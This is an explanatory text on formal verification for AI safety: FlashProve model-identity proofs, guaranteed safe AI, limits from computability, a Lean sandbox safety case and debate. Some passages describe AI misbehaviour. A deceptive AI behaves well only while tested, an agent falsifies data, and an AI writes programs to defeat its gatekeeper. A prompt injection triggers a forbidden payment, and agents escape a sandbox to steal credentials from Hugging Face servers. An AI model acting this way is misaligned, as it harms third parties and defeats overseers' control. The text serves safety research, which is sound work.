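FlashProve is not a Lean proof about a reply. Each reply has a cryptographic proof, and Lean's role is to check the theorems about the protocol that produces these proofs. There are three:

- Completeness: if the provider follows the protocol, the verifier accepts the proof.
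- Soundness: a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the statement itself reveals.

The user can choose between two verifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the slow one, written in Lean, has a theorem showing that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++, has no such theorem, but it gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof. Cedar has a similar arrangement.

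The program that generates the proofs is also unverified. An error in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal something about the weights. The time a proof takes to generate could also reveal something about them. Anthropic warns of the timing risk but did not address it in the first version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

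Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not describe the same system. No theorem connects all three, so a person has to read the Lean statements and compare them. The published files include a visual tool to help. This check matters more because the company credits Claude with the system's improvements, according to Enter.co's *FlashProve*.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick.

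| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the fingerprint | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed on one H100 graphics processor | About 110 tokens (word fragments) per second |
| Extra work | About 72 times the usual processing time per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

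At this speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. According to Anthropic, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours for the same number with the same model. The extra work is still far too much for everyday use, and most conversations are much longer than the limit of 1,024 tokens.

### The integer model and the model people use

The gap between ideal and floating-point arithmetic is a problem here too. FlashProve's proofs cover the integer version of the model, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services use floating-point numbers and often pick tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies written by the ordinary version matched the integer version's first choice at every position.

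An honest provider who serves the ordinary model therefore can't simply add exact proofs to its replies. FlashProve has a looser setting that accepts tokens other than the model's top choice, within limits. But a reply that passes under this setting could still have come from another source, because passing shows only that the text is plausible under the committed model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project, takes the opposite approach. The provider runs its usual floating-point model, records the calculation and then proves that randomly chosen parts of it are correct to within rounding error. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is $2^{-105}$. A provider that could try $2^{64}$ times would have about a $2^{-41}$ chance of escaping detection at least once.

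With Song's default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work requires 691 samples instead of 105, so the proof takes much more computation. Even with the default threshold, proving a reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore suggests proving no more than 1% of replies, chosen so that the provider can't predict them. Unlike FlashProve, which proves an exact statement about a model that few services run, FlashProve-Next proves an approximate statement about the model actually in use.

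### Origin and behaviour

One use Anthropic proposes is testing AI models for safety. Outside evaluators currently can't tell whether the model they tested is the one the public gets. With FlashProve, they could record the fingerprint of the model they tested, and users could check later replies against it. A regulator could similarly require a company to serve only approved models. Users would have to get the fingerprint from the evaluators or another trusted source, because a dishonest provider could publish the fingerprint of an inferior model under a well-known model's name.

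The proof also covers only the prompt in the statement and the parts of the reply that the user chooses to check. Song points out that FlashProve cannot handle hidden prompts, although many services add their own instructions before the user's question.

These proofs show that certain weights turn a certain prompt into a certain reply, not that the reply is good. Such a proof can exist for any weights, including those of a model trained to deceive. Proving that a reply is harmless would require a formal definition of harm, which nobody has. If an email with hidden instructions causes the approved model to request a payment its owner has forbidden, the provider can still produce a valid proof that the approved model made the request.

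## Safety arguments for a whole AI system

The proofs described so far each cover one part of an AI system, such as a library, a permission check or the identity of a model. An owner or a government may also have questions about the whole system, such as whether running it could cause a disaster. An argument about that risk has to cover people, laboratories and power grids as well as code.

### World model, specification and verifier

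In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating the whole question as one verification problem. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

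The world model has to allow for chance, as with a die, and for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. One simple way to do both is to keep a set $W$ of models that fit the evidence and require the same limit on risk in all of them:

$$P_w(\text{harm}) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } w \in W$$

If one of the models in $W$ is accurate, the real risk is at most $\delta$. If none is accurate, the proof can still be valid, but it does not bound the real risk.

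Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests are weak evidence when somebody is trying to break the system. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive AI system may recognize a test and behave well until the test ends.

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring a proof of safety before a system can act at all. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety. As with agents that submit a plan and a proof, nobody would need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

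In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example of how this might extend to neural networks. An automated system studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program to do the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Tegmark concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds, as drugs are. But harmlessness, unlike addition, has no exact specification to prove a program against.

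Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, plan a system called Bastion that would keep policies, world models and proofs in one dependently typed language. An agent would have to write its actions using an interface like this simplified one:

```
type Cmd a
val readfile  : path -> Cmd string
val writefile : path -> string -> Cmd ()
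```

`Cmd a` is the type of commands that return a value of type `a`. The interface hides how the program represents commands, so the agent can build them only from the listed operations. Edinburgh LCF protected its theorems the same way.

Suppose the agent manages a conservation project. It might falsify sensor data to hide the loss of habitat, reveal the location of rare animals to poachers, or choose a measure that is unlikely to work. Denying the agent write access to the sensor data prevents it from falsifying them, and rules about where information may flow prevent it from revealing the animals' location. To rule out an ineffective measure, the agent would have to prove that its choice will probably work, using a causal model that Omar and colleagues leave for many contributors to build.

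### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that these proposals run into problems long before anyone starts on the proof. Omohundro replied in the online discussion that followed.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody has an accurate enough model of the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof did not cover the landing, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites one analysis that found software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

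Omohundro replied that engineers already build reliable bridges without an exact model of every atom. They use design rules based on physics and experiments, and Lean could check that an AI system's design follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules rely on the designer wanting the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said that proofs can't prevent physical failures but can limit their probability.

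This answers Dickson for ordinary engineering, where an approximate model with a safety margin is good enough. It is less convincing for the case that motivated the proposal, because a superintelligent adversary that can find every gap in a system would also look for gaps between the model and the world.

Living things are harder to model than bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk from a DNA synthesis machine stays below some limit. Dickson points out that this could require predicting what a new virus does to a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

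Omohundro's reply is to prove instead that the machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has approved and digitally signed. This theorem would be about software and tamper-resistant hardware, much like theorems about permission checks, and people could plausibly prove it. It wouldn't show that the approved sequences are harmless, which the board would still have to judge. The approach also works only where a list of approved outputs is practical, which it isn't for a chatbot that could be spreading misinformation.

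Even a perfect model needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson cites a 1.4-petabyte map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. At that rate, a complete map would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't always need a detailed simulation. A weight of mass $m$ on an ideal spring of stiffness $k$, with position $x$ and speed $v$, keeps the same total energy

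$$E = \tfrac12 m v^2 + \tfrac12 k x^2 \quad\text{so}\quad |x| \le \sqrt{2E/k}$$

An upper limit on the energy therefore limits how far the weight can move, even if nobody knows its exact position or speed. Another participant doubted that anything this simple exists for a neural network the size of a brain. Omohundro accepted that intelligent systems are hard to predict and proposed constraining what they can do, which again requires a gatekeeper.

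Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. Dickson argued that AI might get better at proving theorems, but that the obstacles were models and data. Human-level AI would only add more experts to fields where experts had already spent millions of hours. Omohundro expected AI systems to reach PhD level at proving theorems by 2026 and to translate engineering knowledge into formal language.

AI has since surpassed that forecast for proofs, but its progress on formal models is mixed. Google DeepMind's agents formally described ARM's processor instructions, but the AI models that Tolmach and Klaus discuss did much worse at describing real programs. Processors and programs are also easier to describe than cells, because people designed them.

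Dickson's last objection is that users can't tell whether the system they are using is the one in the proof. For physical machines, Omohundro suggests hardware that erases its cryptographic keys if somebody tampers with it. For chatbots, Dickson saw no way to check. FlashProve now offers a check that covers the model's weights but not the rest of the service.

### The research programme in 2026

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research funder, had planned an eight-figure grant for a new organization to develop AI specialized in the programme's language for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA cancelled the grant in 2025 because the programme's leaders expected general-purpose AI to acquire these skills anyway. They decided to expand the language and its tools instead.

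So far, that expectation looks right for proofs. General-purpose AI models wrote the proofs about the 239 entry points and about Signal's encryption library. But the formal models in those projects describe processors and operating systems, not people or living cells. Verified software and gatekeepers are the parts of guaranteed safe AI that have advanced furthest. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

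### Why no program can judge every program

A different kind of objection comes from mathematical logic, which shows that no program can always tell whether a given program eventually stops. Suppose a program `halts` could do this. One could then write a program that calls `halts` on itself and does the opposite of the answer. It would loop forever if the answer was "it stops" and stop if the answer was "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

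Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none have. The proof turns a test for the property into a test for stopping:

1. Suppose that a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property.)
2. Choose a program Q that has the property.
3. For any program E, write a new program that first runs E, ignoring its output, and then behaves like Q.
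4. If E stops, the new program has the property. If E runs forever, it doesn't.

A program that could test for the property could therefore also work out whether E stops, which is impossible.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use the same construction for safety, which depends on what happens while a program runs and not just on its result. Let $\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, given input $x$, has broken the rule within $s$ steps. Anyone can check a single case by running the program. Safety is the statement

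$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\,\mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

Consider the claim that a system never violates a given safety property, on any input or at any step. An attacker can refute this claim with one violation, but a defender needs a proof, because no number of clean runs rules out a violation on the next input or step. Logicians call such a claim $\Pi_1$ and its negation, that some violation exists, $\Sigma_1$.

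That proof may be very hard to find. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" (performs a forbidden action) if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Proving this program safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the 18th century. The program behaved safely in a test covering every even number up to 2,000,004.

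Better AI doesn't remove the limit. Kang and Kim show that any bug-finding system that eventually gives up if it finds no bug must report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those programs would make it a perfect test for safety, which can't exist.

People can still prove that a particular program is safe. An invariant, such as the spending gate's total staying within 100, can cover every input and step.

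The impossibility applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so one could in principle check them all, but in practice there are far too many.

### A safe program without a proof

Some safe programs have no proof of safety at all in a given theory, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules such as Lean's. Let T be a theory that can describe how programs run, and let D be this program:

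> Search through all proofs in T for a proof that D never opens the safe. If you find one, open the safe.

A standard technique lets a program refer to its own code in this way. Suppose T proves that D never opens the safe. Then D eventually finds the proof and opens the safe. Because that run is finite, T also proves that D opens the safe, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, no such proof exists, and D searches forever and never opens the safe, but T can't prove that it never does.

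The argument above is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T proves "if T is consistent, D is safe". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that D is safe, which a consistent T can't do. So no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

For most safety proofs this is a minor worry. Kang and Kim point out that a proved $\Pi_1$ statement is true as long as the theory is consistent. If the statement were false, some run would violate it, and the theory could prove the violation by following that run, so the theory would be inconsistent. A safety proof therefore replaces doubt about a new program with doubt about a shared theory that logicians have studied for a century. A stronger theory can prove T consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger theory.

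### No complete rulebook

Pérez-Acle's main result concerns a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether either rulebook can be both complete and free of mistakes.

| Requirement | Can a rulebook cover all compliant programs? | Can a rulebook cover all violating programs? |
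|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | No | Yes |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Only the violations in the top row leave conclusive evidence, namely the run in which the safe opens. If a program has published something when given one secret but nothing yet when given another, it may be leaking the secret or it may just be slow. An unanswered request might still get an answer, and a program's past answers don't prove that it will answer the next request.

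No rulebook can cover every safe program. For any program E, one can write a new program that runs E and then opens the safe. The new program is safe exactly when E runs forever, so a complete rulebook would contain evidence of safety for every E that runs forever. One could then run E while searching for that evidence. Eventually either E would stop or the search would succeed, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that.

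More generally, evidence can confirm that a system meets a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can show it. Such a record can show that an agent followed the rule "publish a signed statement before acting", but not that something "never" happens or "always eventually" happens. People who write rules for AI agents can sometimes choose requirements that evidence can confirm.

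The safe programs that a rulebook misses aren't necessarily huge. A program like D, which looks for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one, is only slightly longer than the code that checks certificates. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with four checkers, it needed fewer than 950 extra characters.

A time limit makes every question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But a program can call the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict. So in the worst case, a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than one that runs the program in a sandbox.

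Ordinary programs rarely cause this much trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But these random programs are nothing like those an AI agent writes, and the danger is greatest when somebody writes a program to defeat the check. A capable AI system trying to get past its gatekeeper could write such a program.

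A useful gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let $O$ be the programs it must admit and $P$ all the permitted ones. It needs a set $A$ that it can check, with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

Linux's eBPF verifier works on this principle, so it rejects some safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's exhaustive study of tiny systems, the simplest safety check accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

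Omohundro argued informally that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because people can design systems to be verifiable. Kang and Kim likewise recommend constructing a system that contains an agent so that the system has a safety proof before deployment. So these theorems limit what a gatekeeper can accept, but they don't rule out guaranteed safe AI. Dickson's objections are more serious in practice, because a bad world model can invalidate the safety argument even for a system that was carefully designed to be provable.

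### A sandbox argument, claim by claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents with its production safeguards switched off, in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that it had tested beforehand. Kang and Kim recount that the agents escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they ran code on dozens of servers and stole credentials.

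The argument that such a sandbox is safe can be written in Lean:

```lean
theorem contained (Action : Type)
    (Leaves Monitored Allowed Harmful : Action → Prop)
    (routes  : ∀ a, Leaves a → Monitored a)
    (monitor : ∀ a, Monitored a → Leaves a → Allowed a)
    (policy  : ∀ a, Allowed a → ¬ Harmful a) :
    ∀ a, Leaves a → ¬ Harmful a :=
  fun a h => policy a (monitor a (routes a h) h)
```

The conclusion is that no action that leaves the sandbox is harmful. In the proof, `routes` shows that an action that leaves the sandbox passed through the monitor, `monitor` shows that the policy allows it, and `policy` shows that it is harmless. Each premise needs a different kind of support.

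| Premise | In words | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| `routes` | Every action that gets out goes through the monitor. | A judgement that the list of exits is complete, or a theorem about a model of the network plus a judgement that the model fits |
| `monitor` | The monitor lets out only what the policy allows. | A theorem about the monitor's code, plus measurements of whether the hardware works |
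| `policy` | Everything the policy allows is harmless. | A judgement about what counts as harm and what outsiders could do with the permitted actions |

In July, `routes` was false because agents could use the registry to send requests to other servers. The tests treated it only as a channel for fetching packages. The theorem `contained` is still correct, and the kernel would accept it today. Kang and Kim similarly point out that if a full safety proof for the sandbox had modeled the registry as only fetching packages, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

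A valid derivation can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises warrant. The conclusion of `contained` can be false only if at least one premise is false, so

$$P(\text{conclusion false}) \le P(\texttt{routes}\text{ false}) + P(\texttt{monitor}\text{ false}) + P(\texttt{policy}\text{ false})$$

Suppose reviewers put these doubts at 5%, 1% and 4%. The argument then shows only that the chance of a harmful escape is at most 10%. If proving the monitor correct reduces the 1% to almost nothing, the limit falls to about 9%. A better inventory of the exits could then lower it further, but more work on the monitor would hardly help.

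If 3,000 independent attacks on a sandbox all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such attacks would succeed, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. That estimate applies only to attacks of the kind they tried, and the agents in July combined vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

Writing the argument formally still helps in practice, because Lean won't accept the proof without the assumption `routes`. The proof's author has to state it, and a reviewer can then ask about the package registry.

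Kang and Kim point out that many proofs can share most of their trusted base, including the checker and the theory, so scrutinizing these shared parts benefits every proof that uses them. But people have to judge the fit between the model and the deployed system again for every system, and attackers also test that fit.

### A Lean proof about debate

People have also machine-checked a few results about how to supervise AI systems. One concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question too complicated for a person to judge directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a debate protocol in which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. Irving proved in Lean that the protocol works.

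Roughly, one debater breaks the task into small steps and gives an answer for each. The other debater can challenge a step, and human judges examine only that step. Judges don't always give the same answer, so the protocol treats each answer as a probability, such as a 70% chance that a judge would say yes.

Suppose changing each of these probabilities by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$. The judges then need to measure the disputed probability to within about $1/K$, which takes a number of judgements proportional to $K^2$. For a given $K$, this number is the same whether the task has a thousand steps or a billion.

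In a safety case, this theorem would support the claim that the rules of the debate favour the honest side. Researchers would need other kinds of evidence to show that $K$ is small for the task and that people judge single steps well, since a consistent human error would carry through to the final answer. They would also need to show that training produces debaters that use the honest strategy.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

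Gödel's theorem causes a more direct problem for an AI system that designs its own successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, and it is designing a smarter successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's future proofs in advance, so it might try to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. But T would then prove its own consistency, because a contradiction can't be true. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent T can't do this.

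Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, got around this by assuming an extra axiom. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, and their axiom was that a certain enormous infinite set exists, which the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove. This let them construct a model of the logic inside the logic and show that statements have the same meaning in both. They could then infer a statement from the fact that it is provable. With an infinite series of such axioms, the method extends to systems that replace themselves repeatedly.

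The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied this problem, did not expect anyone to build practical AI systems this way. MIRI explains in a document from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that writing such ideas as code tests whether they work. MIRI also hoped to encourage developers of theorem provers to build tools for systems that change over time.

The difficulty arises only if the successor will act on new proofs that nobody has checked. Replacing the spending gate with a better one doesn't cause this difficulty. The old system can check a proof that the new gate never lets the total exceed 100, because that is an ordinary theorem about the new gate's code.
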